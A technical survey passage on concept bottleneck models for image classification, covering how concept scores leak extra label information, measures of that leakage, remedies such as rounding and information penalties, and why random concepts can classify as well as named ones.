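Joint training lets the encoder shape its scores to suit the task, but scores can leak information about the task even when the encoder is trained separately. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. Half the digits were odd, so the true concept values would have allowed only 50 percent accuracy, but the network reached 69 percent.

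The encoder had never received a label for odd or even, so training did not push it to encode that information in its scores. The scores still carried it because a network's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Two images that are both clearly not a 4 can get different low scores because they look different. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and position along that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

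On a simple artificial data set, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even the form of an encoder's output affected how well it predicted the label. True concepts predicted the label with 74.5 percent accuracy, while the scores of a separately trained encoder predicted it with 95.9 percent. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5 percent. None of these gains is evidence that the concepts matter to the task.

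Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another of their experiments, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only the first two. If those two differ in sign, the third decides the label, so a model that uses only the correct concept values can be at most 75 percent accurate. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 percent unless the concept loss had a large weight. Each of the two concept scores also partly predicted the sign of the third number, although the numbers were unrelated in the data.

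### Scores that depend on the wrong pixels

A concept's name also suggests where in the picture the evidence should be. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested whether it was there using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. This happened in independently trained models as well as jointly trained ones. The paper cautions that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for concept models, so the maps alone don't prove that the scores rely on the wrong parts of the picture.

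Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested more directly whether a concept's score depends on pixels outside its region, by changing those pixels and measuring how far the score moved. Their artificial images had a triangle or a square at each of several positions, and the shape at one position gave no information about the others. The models identified every shape correctly, but the most disruptive changes the researchers found outside a concept's region moved its score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In seven-layer models, such changes moved it by more than 0.9.

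Such a search can produce images unlike any a model would receive in use. A milder test blacked out parts of real photographs. In CUB, hiding the body part that a concept describes changed its score by 0.113 on average, while hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail after the tail was blacked out. The difference was larger on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, at 0.144 against 0.095.

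A third test compared real images that shared one concept value but differed in others. Scores for the shared concept varied less when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. This suggests collecting training examples that break up the usual combinations.

Raman and colleagues treat computing a concept score from the wrong part of the image as a separate problem from leakage, since either can occur without the other. A "grey tail" score computed from the bird's head may contain no information about the species beyond the tail's colour, while one computed only from tail pixels may still encode the species. In both cases, the "grey tail" score does not mean that the model has found a grey tail.

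### Why accurate bird concepts are weak evidence

The bird data make this shortcut easy, because Koh and colleagues' majority vote lets a network get every concept right by recognising the species. A network that misidentified 17.5 percent of birds, as their standard network did, would still get only about 3 percent of concept values wrong if each wrong species differed from the right one in 20 of the 112 attributes. Their concept models had about the same error rate.

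Correlations among concepts have a similar effect, and Raman and colleagues put a bound on it. Suppose there are $s$ clues to a concept, each of them a value of some other concept. Each clue occurs with probability at least $\beta$ and, when it does, predicts the concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only the other concepts has an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s.$$

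The second term is the chance that no clue occurs, if the clues occur independently. With twenty clues that each occur 20 percent of the time and are wrong 2 percent of the time, the bound is about 3 percent. A concept predictor can therefore be very accurate without using any evidence for its own concept.

Annotating each photograph separately gives a harder test, because two crows can then have different values. In one experiment on CUB without the majority vote, a jointly trained model identified about 70 percent of species correctly, compared with about 40 percent for a sequentially trained one. When annotated concept values replaced the predicted ones, the joint model fell to about 15 percent and the sequential model to about 30 percent, while an independently trained model reached about 50 percent. Noise in the annotations lowers all three figures, but noise alone would not explain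 why the joint model lost so much more accuracy than the sequential one.

The extra information went mostly into concepts that rarely vary, such as an attribute that almost no bird has. The less a concept varied, the further its joint scores tended to be from the sequential model's scores, although the strength of this relation differed a lot between training settings. A nearly constant score carries little information about its own concept, which leaves more room for a code. The codes were surprisingly similar when two joint models started from the same pretrained image network, and one model's label predictor could use the other's scores with little loss of accuracy. Models trained from scratch did not share a code.

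### Two ways to measure leakage

The most direct measure is how much the scores reveal about the label once the true concepts are known. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, both define leakage as

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C),$$

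where $Y$ is the label, $C$ the true concept values, $\hat C$ the model's scores and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. In the striped example with equally common labels, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label and the score removes it, so the leakage is one bit.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate this quantity by training two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and another that predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. The estimate is the difference between their average losses. In artificial data with thirty known levels of leakage, the estimates generally fell as leakage fell. A few were negative, which the true quantity cannot be, so small estimates should be treated with caution.

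The measure also can't detect leakage when the true concepts already determine the label, because $H(Y\mid C)$ is then zero and the measured leakage is zero too, whatever the encoder does. On the CUB bird data with species-wide annotations and all 112 concepts, the scores could contain a complete code for the species and the measured leakage would still be zero.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, avoid this by examining one concept at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

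$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

or zero if that is negative. It compares how much the predicted value $\hat C_i$ and the true value $C_i$ each reveal about the label. For 200 equally common species, a full code in one score reveals all 7.6 bits of the label, while a true yes-or-no concept can reveal at most one. The leakage score is then at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

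Their interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts. It first scales the information that two values $A$ and $B$ share by the uncertainty in each:

$$r(A,B)=\frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}.$$

The score for concepts $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=r(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)-r(C_i,C_j),$$

or zero if that is negative. It is positive when two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than their true values do. Averaging over concepts, or over pairs, gives one figure of each kind for a whole model.

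These scores miss a different case. Suppose the encoder raises the fur score slightly for bright backgrounds and lowers it for dark ones. It shifts the tail score in the same direction as the fur score for cats and in the opposite direction for dogs. If cats and dogs are equally common and brightness is unrelated to species, neither shift alone reveals the animal or predicts the other shift, but the two together always identify the animal. Both of Parisini and colleagues' scores would be zero, while the first measure would detect that the shifts encode the species.

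A low score can also mean that the model hardly uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs in a single training run. An ordinary bottleneck model had a concepts-task score of 0.052, and an energy-based model had 0.002. The energy-based model predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so there was no reason for its concepts to carry a code.

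### What makes a model leak

Ordinary accuracy figures can miss large differences in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, changing only the weight of the concept loss, from 0.1 in the first to 0.01 in the second. Both models got every concept and label right. When true concept values replaced the predicted ones, the first model lost no accuracy, while the second fell 67 percentage points short of a predictor trained on true concepts. The leakage scores distinguished the two models without this replacement. Across six data sets, the concepts-task score's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 and was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in five.

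Parisini and colleagues then varied the models' design to find the causes of leakage. A small weight on the concept loss increased leakage. Raising the weight reduced leakage, but never to zero, and a very large weight made the models hard to train. The lowest leakage was higher with logits, which can take any value, than with probabilities. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.

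A label predictor that was too simple for the task increased the extra information in the concept scores in seven of nine cases. This is a problem for designers, who often choose a linear layer because people can read its weights. If the label depends on a combination such as "striped or winged, but not both", a linear layer cannot compute it from the true concepts. Joint training can then lead the encoder to build part of that combination into the concept scores, so the scores no longer match their names, even though the weights are still readable.

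Concept embedding models pass on a vector of numbers for each concept, which gives the encoder even more room to pass on extra information. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors carried information about the label at every training setting they tried. Stronger concept supervision helps in ordinary models, but here it made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own.

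### Rounding the scores

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. In the striped example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, which removes the code. Havasi and colleagues wanted to do this without losing accuracy. They argue that hard models, which use rounded scores, are less accurate because concepts may be missing and because the encoder usually predicts each concept separately. If an animal has either fur or scales but not both, and the encoder gives each a 50 percent chance, separate predictions imply a 25 percent chance that the animal has both.

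Their autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, using the image and all the concepts it has already predicted. Once it has settled on fur, it can rule out scales. For missing concepts they add unnamed extra units, which belong with the models that have a second path beside the concepts. On CUB with all 112 concepts, they obtained these percentages:

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
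|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Soft, joint, concept weight 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The first row is a striking case of leakage. That model almost never got all of a bird's concepts right, yet it identified the species as well as any model in the table. The hard model in the last row matched its species accuracy.

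The comparison is not entirely fair to the soft models, because their label predictor was a single linear layer, while the hard models had a small neural network. The independent soft model and the plain hard model have encoders trained for the same goal, so rounding cannot explain the gap between 48.1 and 68.0 percent. Part of the gap may come from training length, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60.

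In the last row, the two figures are almost equal. We would expect this from an encoder that recognises the species and fills in its list of attributes, since species-wide annotations make predicting the attributes nearly the same task as recognising the species. Rounding the concept scores removes information encoded in their exact values, but it can't make the "black wing" score depend on the wing.

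The models in the last two rows draw 200 lists of zeros and ones according to the encoder's probabilities and average the resulting predictions, rather than rounding the probabilities to a single list. The probabilities therefore still affect the answer, but the label predictor learns from true concept values, so it can't learn a code hidden in the probabilities.

If the encoder and label predictor train together, even a single list of hard concepts can carry a code. One such code numbers fifteen concepts from 1 to 15 in binary and, for each of the four binary places, records whether an odd or even number of the concepts present have a 1 there. The four results form a message with 16 possible values. Flipping a concept changes exactly the results for the places where its number has a 1, so flipping concept 5, which is 0101, changes the second and fourth. The encoder can therefore send any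 of the 16 messages by falsifying at most one concept. Two groups of fifteen give 256 messages, enough to identify 200 species with at most two errors among 112 concepts, so concept accuracy would never fall below 98.2 percent.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular code, and independent training doesn't reward the encoder for learning one. Still, the example shows that rounding limits the amount of information in each concept score but doesn't determine what that information is.

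Whether independently trained hard concepts leak depends partly on how leakage is defined. Parisini and colleagues say they cannot leak, and measured scores close to zero for such models. Mahinpei and colleagues say that hard concepts can also encode more than intended. They made a hundred concepts by splitting the space of digit images at random and recording which side each image fell on. These concepts mean nothing to a person, but they predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78 percent accuracy as hard values and 92 percent as soft ones. The 78 percent reflects information about the digits in the random splits themselves, so it would not count as leakage under a definition that compares scores with true concept values. It still shows that hard concepts can predict well without being a meaningful explanation.

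Rounding the concept scores barely reduced accuracy in many of Parisini and colleagues' experiments. Hard models were clearly less accurate than soft ones only when the label predictor was too simple. In that case, soft models reached 99.8 percent accuracy on the three-dimensional shapes and hard models reached 85.4 percent.

### Finding the leak with decision trees

A designer who keeps soft concepts can at least find out which predictions depend on the extra information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo do this with decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. They first train a tree on true, hard concepts. At the end of each path, they try to extend the tree using the encoder's scores for concepts that already appear on that path. All the examples that reach that point gave the same answers about those concepts, so any useful new split must come from extra information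 in the scores.

In one case, the hard tree could not separate red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. The extension separated them by whether the score for "solid breast pattern" was below 70 percent. A user can see this rule and decide whether to trust it, but the tree does not show whether the lower score reflects a less solid pattern or the encoder's recognition of the species.

For handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s described by concepts such as length and thickness, only three of fifteen paths gained an extension when the encoder was trained separately. On one of them, accuracy rose from 44.9 to 57.7 percent with 0.23 bits of leakage. With a jointly trained encoder, the same path reached 80.7 percent with 0.97 bits. But confining leakage to the ends of the paths limits accuracy. On CUB with 45 concepts, the extended tree identified 47.4 percent of birds correctly, compared with 46.5 percent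 for the hard tree and 55.6 percent for an unrestricted tree on soft scores. Very large trees are also hard to inspect.

### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the training objective instead. The ordinary concept loss rewards a score for containing its concept but does not directly penalise anything else it contains. They add a penalty on

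$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j),$$

the information that the internal value $Z_j$ for concept $j$ still carries about the input $X$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent, in proportion to the squared distance.

The encoder also adds random noise to each value, with a standard deviation of 1. The pull towards a target would not by itself prevent a code that relies on very small differences between values, but the noise makes such a code hard to read. If two kinds of striped image had the values 3.2 and 2.8, someone who saw one noisy value could tell which kind it was only about 58 percent of the time.

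Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some properties out of the concept set and testing how much of the uncertainty about them the internal values removed, beyond what the concepts already removed. MPI3D contains images of a robotic arm holding objects. The table gives percentages for four strengths of the penalty:

| Penalty | MPI3D: uncertainty removed | MPI3D: task accuracy | CUB: uncertainty removed | CUB: task accuracy |
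|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Low | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 46.0 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| High | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty removed all the measured leakage. Task accuracy fell by 75 percentage points while concept accuracy stayed at 100 percent, which means nearly everything the ordinary model achieved had come from outside its concepts. The low penalty removed more than half of the measured leakage but lowered task accuracy by only seven points, so a model can depend heavily on the leakage that remains.

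The penalty worked less well on real photographs. On CUB, the strongest setting left more than half of the leakage, and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, it reduced leakage only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is hard when images vary so much.

On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that autoregressive models removed 28.2 percent of the uncertainty, as much as an ordinary bottleneck model. They took this measurement before the values became zeros and ones, so it does not necessarily contradict Havasi and colleagues. The autoregressive model's task accuracy was 24.2 percent, so the extra information evidently did not reach its label predictor.

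They regard the loss of accuracy as the correct result when the concepts are incomplete, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and worth keeping. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report that a related penalty avoids the trade-off. It limits all information the concept values carry about the input, including information about the concepts themselves, and relies on the other training terms to preserve what the task needs. On CUB, it raised the accuracy of a soft joint model from 70.8 to 72.7 percent and that of an independently trained hard model from 64.4 to 69.1 percent. On a collection of everyday objects, a soft joint model rose from 79.7 to as much as 86.0 percent, close to the 86.6 percent of a network without concepts.

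Galliamov and colleagues attribute these gains to cleaner concepts, but the gains could also come from less overfitting, since a penalty on information makes a network less likely to memorise its training images. Removing information that the task needs cannot by itself make a model more accurate. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the leak has stopped.

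## Random concepts that classify as well as named ones

The leaks described so far depended on what an encoder had learned from annotated concepts. An untrained concept layer with random weights can also support accurate answers if it has enough concepts and a good image network beneath it. Researchers noticed this in models designed to avoid the cost of annotation.

### Concept names from a language model

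Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features would help to distinguish each class in a photo. They scored each resulting phrase, or concept, against each image with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images with matching texts. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text, and a matching image and text should get similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then trained a linear layer to predict the class from the scores.

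LaBo also uses CLIP scores but takes 50 concepts per class by default, or 10,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. Label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2023, works with image networks other than CLIP. It trains one linear layer to imitate CLIP's concept scores from the image network's output, and a second to predict the class using few non-zero weights.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) takes concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and the detector searches each training image for the concepts proposed for its class. The concept layer of the paper's model, also called VLG-CBM, learns to predict which concepts the detector found.

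Yan and colleagues tested how much the phrases mattered by replacing them with one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 concepts on CUB, which is also the number of values CLIP uses to represent an image, the random words did as well as GPT-3's phrases. With 256 they did only slightly worse, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply. Phrases that combined random colours with "wings" did worse than random words in large sets, because similar phrases give overlapping scores, but better in small ones. So with few concepts, it helped if the words related to birds.

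### Why random directions are enough

Yan and colleagues suggested that CLIP places random phrases at nearly right angles to one another, so that a large set of scores preserves the whole image description. Srivastava and colleagues proved a more general result for random weights. Let $z$ be the $d$ numbers by which a pretrained network represents an image. A concept layer with $k$ concepts computes the scores $W_c z$, where every entry of the matrix $W_c$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Now take any linear function of the representation, $f(z)=w^\top z+b$, such as an ordinary classifier's score for "cardinal". If a second linear layer receives only the concept scores and has the best possible weights, its expected squared error in reproducing $f$ satisfies

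$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|_2^2, & k<d,\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d.\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the representation's largest variance along any direction, and $\|w\|_2^2$ is the squared length of the original weight vector.

When $k\ge d$, the columns of a random $W_c$ are linearly independent with probability 1, so there is a matrix $W_c^+$ for which $W_c^+W_c$ is the identity. If the second layer has weights $\tilde w=(W_c^+)^\top w$ and the same constant $b$, its output on the scores $W_c z$ is $\tilde w^\top W_c z+b=w^\top(W_c^+W_c)z+b=w^\top z+b$, which is exactly the original output.

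The second layer undoes the random mixing and then applies the original classifier. Suppose a network represents each image by two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that the "pizza" score is $z_1+z_2$ and the "jurisprudence" score is $z_1-z_2$. A classifier that computes $3z_1-z_2$ can be rewritten exactly as the "pizza" score plus twice the "jurisprudence" score.

With fewer concepts than dimensions, the second layer can only use weight vectors that are combinations of the $k$ random directions. On average, these capture a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$ and miss the rest. For a representation of 1,024 numbers, the bound as a share of $\lambda_{\max}\|w\|_2^2$ is:

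| Random concepts | Bound on expected error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% |
| 256 | 75% |
| 512 | 50% |
| 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 1,024 | 0 |

If the representation varied equally in all directions, a constant guess would have an error of exactly $\lambda_{\max}\|w\|_2^2$, so 512 random concepts would remove half of that error. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, which usually makes the true error smaller than the bound. A classifier can also be correct despite errors in its scores, as long as the right class still has the highest score.

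Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how few concepts can be enough. Suppose the representation really varies in only $m$ of its $d$ dimensions, with the columns of a matrix $U$ as the directions. Let $P$ be the random concept matrix and $W_g$ the weights of the original classifier. Then $m$ random concepts allow exact recovery, even if each score first passes through a reversible squashing function $\sigma$:

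$$h(c)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_g\,U(PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c)\right).$$

The label predictor $h$ reverses the squashing, reconstructs the representation and classifies it as before. (The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which has the same role as $W_c^+$ above.) If a representation of 1,024 numbers varies in only 60 dimensions, 60 random concepts are enough to reconstruct it.

This universality is narrower than that of the rule-based model, whose selector could in principle reach any answer from the image. Random concepts recover any linear classifier on the representation, but no others. If the network represents two gulls identically, no concepts computed from that representation can separate them. The fitting power comes from the pretrained network. Random concepts computed from raw pixels would recover only linear classifiers on pixels, which recognise birds poorly.

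Training finds this solution easily because fitting a linear layer to fixed scores is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. In the zero case, any 1,024 independent directions work, random or not, including ones that accurately detect beaks and wings. High accuracy from a large concept set is therefore not evidence for or against the names.

### Two linear layers or one

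*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness a "linearity problem". If the concept layer and the label predictor are both linear, together they are equivalent to a single linear layer on the representation. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, such models were more than 85 percent accurate even when their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

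To fix this, they put a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two layers of the concept encoder. Using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points. Accuracy with relevant concepts was 82.3 percent, or 85.5 percent when the label predictor also learned to imitate an ordinary linear classifier, which reached 91.3 percent.

Tapli and colleagues overstate the effect of the ReLU when they say it forces predictions to pass through the concepts. For any number $t$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$, so a wide enough encoder can still compute every linear concept layer, including a random one. Since the architecture still allows the old solution, the drop in accuracy must come from what the encoder learns when it imitates the scores of irrelevant concepts. The collapse into one layer does not make a concept false either,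 since a linear detector can be good at detecting whiskers. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of whether their models leak.

They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, the 100 highest concept scores are turned into probabilities and their entropy is computed, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The maximum, 4.61, would mean all 100 scores were equal. On CUB, the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31, not far below Roman law at 4.49. The check can reveal an irrelevant list, but a few scores can stand out for the wrong reasons.

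### Allowing five concepts per class

Random concepts need numbers to work, so Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models that use equally few. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class in the label predictor:

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{n_1+n_2+\dots+n_C}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $n_i$ is the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for class $i$. A bird classifier with 200 species and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. To reach a target, Srivastava and colleagues train the label predictor with a penalty on its weights, pick the version closest to the target and remove the smallest weights that remain.

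They chose five because a person can easily look through five concepts. The table gives each model's accuracy at that level, in percent. The random layers had between 512 and 4,096 concepts to choose from. LM4CV, Yan and colleagues' method, searches for a small set of informative phrases.

| Model | CIFAR-10, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | CUB, bird network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 67.55 | 18.04 | 25.37 | 68.91 |
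| LM4CV | 53.72 | 3.77 | 3.63 | – |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 24.27 | 41.97 | – |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 52.88 | 31.35 | 53.51 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 59.74 | 60.38 | 75.79 |

With CLIP features and an NEC limit of 5, VLG-CBM is more accurate than the random layer by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 42 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The limit puts LM4CV at a disadvantage because its label predictor gives every concept a weight for every class. It can therefore use only five concepts for the whole task, while the other models can choose a different five for each class.

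In the last column, the random layer beat Label-free CBM by 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this accuracy measures what the concepts mean. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, the random layer scored 73.44 percent and Label-free CBM 69.11. The image network in this test, a ResNet-18, had already been trained on CUB and identified 76.70 percent of the birds on its own. Its representation was therefore organised around species, and many random directions in it would help to tell species apart. Label-free CBM had to reproduce CLIP's scores, which may have discarded some of the network's information about birds.

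Limiting each class to five concepts also constrains the model less than it seems to. The theorem's bound for five random concepts applies to concepts fixed in advance, but training picks the five most useful for each class from hundreds. The model then chooses the highest-scoring of 200 species, so its prediction can depend on every concept in the layer.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each bird photograph, without replacing them with the majority vote for the species. The best classifier identified 37.5 percent of the birds, while the random layer identified nearly twice as many using meaningless concepts. The 37.5 percent is not a strict upper limit, because only one annotator labelled each photograph and an image can show more than yes-or-no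 attributes record.

### Do five concepts explain the decision?

Designers often show users only the concepts that contributed most to an answer. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' bird examples, LaBo's top five concepts, including "one of the most beautiful north american songbirds", contributed about 0.02 each, while all the others together contributed 41.25.

To test how much such lists leave out, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each CUB class, set the rest to zero and measured the share of predictions that changed. It was 49.21 percent for Label-free CBM, 81.40 percent for LaBo and 98.34 percent for LM4CV, but 0.12 percent for VLG-CBM.

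The three high figures show that a list of five concepts was a poor explanation of those models' predictions. VLG-CBM's low figure follows almost directly from its training, since its label predictor already had an NEC of 5 and the other three had no limit. Most of its classes had about five non-zero weights, so there was little to prune. A random layer trained to the same limit should pass the test just as easily. The pruning test can establish that a short explanation is complete, but not that its concept names are correct.

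### Birds that look like pizza

A model could satisfy the strictest sparsity limit even if its concept names were meaningless. If training turned a concept named "pizza" into a cardinal detector, the label predictor would need only that concept to recognise cardinals. The random-concept theorem does not cover this case, because the "pizza" direction would no longer be random.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained VLG-CBM after replacing its bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza", made from random dictionary words. The prefix "bird" made the object detector more likely to find something. The model nearly matched the accuracy of the network without concepts while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

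Random names can work as well as real ones because of how VLG-CBM gets its labels. The detector searches for a concept only in images of the class for which the language model proposed it. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the cardinal class, every positive example of it is a cardinal, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every image for every concept, accuracy fell for both real and random names, and real names did slightly better when the model could use only a few concepts.

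On CUB, at least, VLG-CBM's lead over the random layer does not show that the model recognised the features it named, because random names would have produced much the same accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with CUB's concept labels and found a precision of about 72 percent, so more than a quarter of its detections were wrong by that standard.

### Counting concepts for each decision

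De Santis and colleagues also replaced NEC with the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is measured for individual decisions. A low NEC limits each class to one short list of concepts for all its images. This is restrictive when the images vary, as with pineapples growing in a field or peeled on a plate. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total.

For one image and one class, let $u_k$ be the size of concept $k$'s score times its weight, ignoring the sign, and sort these contributions from largest to smallest. The count is the smallest $\kappa$ for which

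$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u_{(s)}\ge\tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k,$$

and NCC is the average over all images and classes. De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. In one correct prediction of a great grey shrike, the five largest contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", then 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23, with nothing substantial after them. The top three cover 94 percent of the total and the top four cover 97 percent, so the count is four. With $\tau=1$, NCC equals NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero.

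They use the measure to compare models with their own design, M-CBM, which takes its concepts from the image network itself. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a set of features with only a few active at a time, finds candidate concepts. GPT-4.1 names each concept based on images that activate it strongly, then labels about 1,000 images for it. A new concept layer learns from these labels. At an NCC of 5 on CUB, M-CBM reached 73.70 percent accuracy. VLG-CBM with the corrected labelling reached 69.12 percent, Label-free CBM 58.08 percent, and the network without concepts 76.67 percent.

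M-CBM was more accurate than versions with random names when it could use three to five concepts per decision, and about as accurate at ten or more. De Santis and colleagues accept that NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, since models with random names remain far more accurate than chance. A small NCC also leaves up to 5 percent of the average decision's contributions unexplained, which could be enough to decide between two species with similar scores.

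### Testing the names themselves

Since accuracy does not show whether a concept matches its name, Schmalwasser and colleagues argue for testing the concept layer directly. They call the layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the task's images, and they identify two ways it can be unfaithful even without leakage.

Some designers train concept detectors on a separate, annotated collection of images. A "striped" detector trained on fabrics may work badly on fish. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell the annotated images from those of the main task. The more easily it does so, the weaker the guarantee that the detector will work on the main task. Other designers take their labels from a model such as CLIP. Random mistakes in those labels tend to cancel out, but the concept layer learns the consistent ones. If CLIP always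 labels sky as "clouds" too, the layer will learn that clouds are present in every clear sky.

For visual concepts, one can also restrict where the evidence comes from. Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual image network with one that computes each feature from a small patch of the photograph. The accuracy with which a classifier could identify species from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, close to what the human annotations support. But models trained on species-wide labels still used the bird's head as evidence for concepts about its body, wings and tail. Limiting the patch size makes such errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

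### When the test does the fitting

A label predictor can classify accurately even from meaningless concepts. Some tests of faithfulness may have a similar problem, because they also train a network on top of the concepts. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) examined this problem for post-hoc explanations made up of concept directions and the importance of each. Researchers test such an explanation with a read-out, a function meant to reproduce the network's output from the concept values. Close agreement between the read-out and the network is supposed to show that the explanation is faithful.

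Kumar and Ahuja tried several read-outs on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the weights of the network's own final layer. They spoiled it first by randomising the importances and then by randomising the directions as well. The table shows how often two of the read-outs chose the same top class as the network, in percent:

| Explanation | Learned two-layer read-out | Fixed linear read-out |
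|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0 | 100 |
| Random importances | 9.0 | 97.5 |
| Fully random | 97.6 | 1.3 |

The learned read-out, with about a million adjustable weights, gave the fully random explanation a nearly perfect score and the perfect explanation a very low one. Its flexibility reversed the ranking here instead of raising every score. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same read-out with a different loss, it scored about 6 percent on all three explanations. It also made no use of the importances, so randomising them had no effect.

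The fixed read-out put the three explanations in the right order, but its agreement with the network on the top class barely changed when the importances were random. Other measures were more sensitive, including the correlation between the read-out's ranking of all classes and the network's ranking, which fell from 1.00 to 0.13.

A linear read-out alone doesn't prevent the problem. The label predictor in the random-concept theorem is also linear, and it can recover the original classifier because its weights can be set freely in training. Kumar and Ahuja's read-out has no weights to train. It multiplies each concept value by the importance assigned in the explanation and adds up the results, so it cannot correct for wrong concepts or importances.

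## Models with a second path beside the concepts

Rounding concept scores, or penalising the extra information in them, can greatly reduce accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. Some designers therefore keep the named concepts and add a side channel that openly carries the missing information past them.

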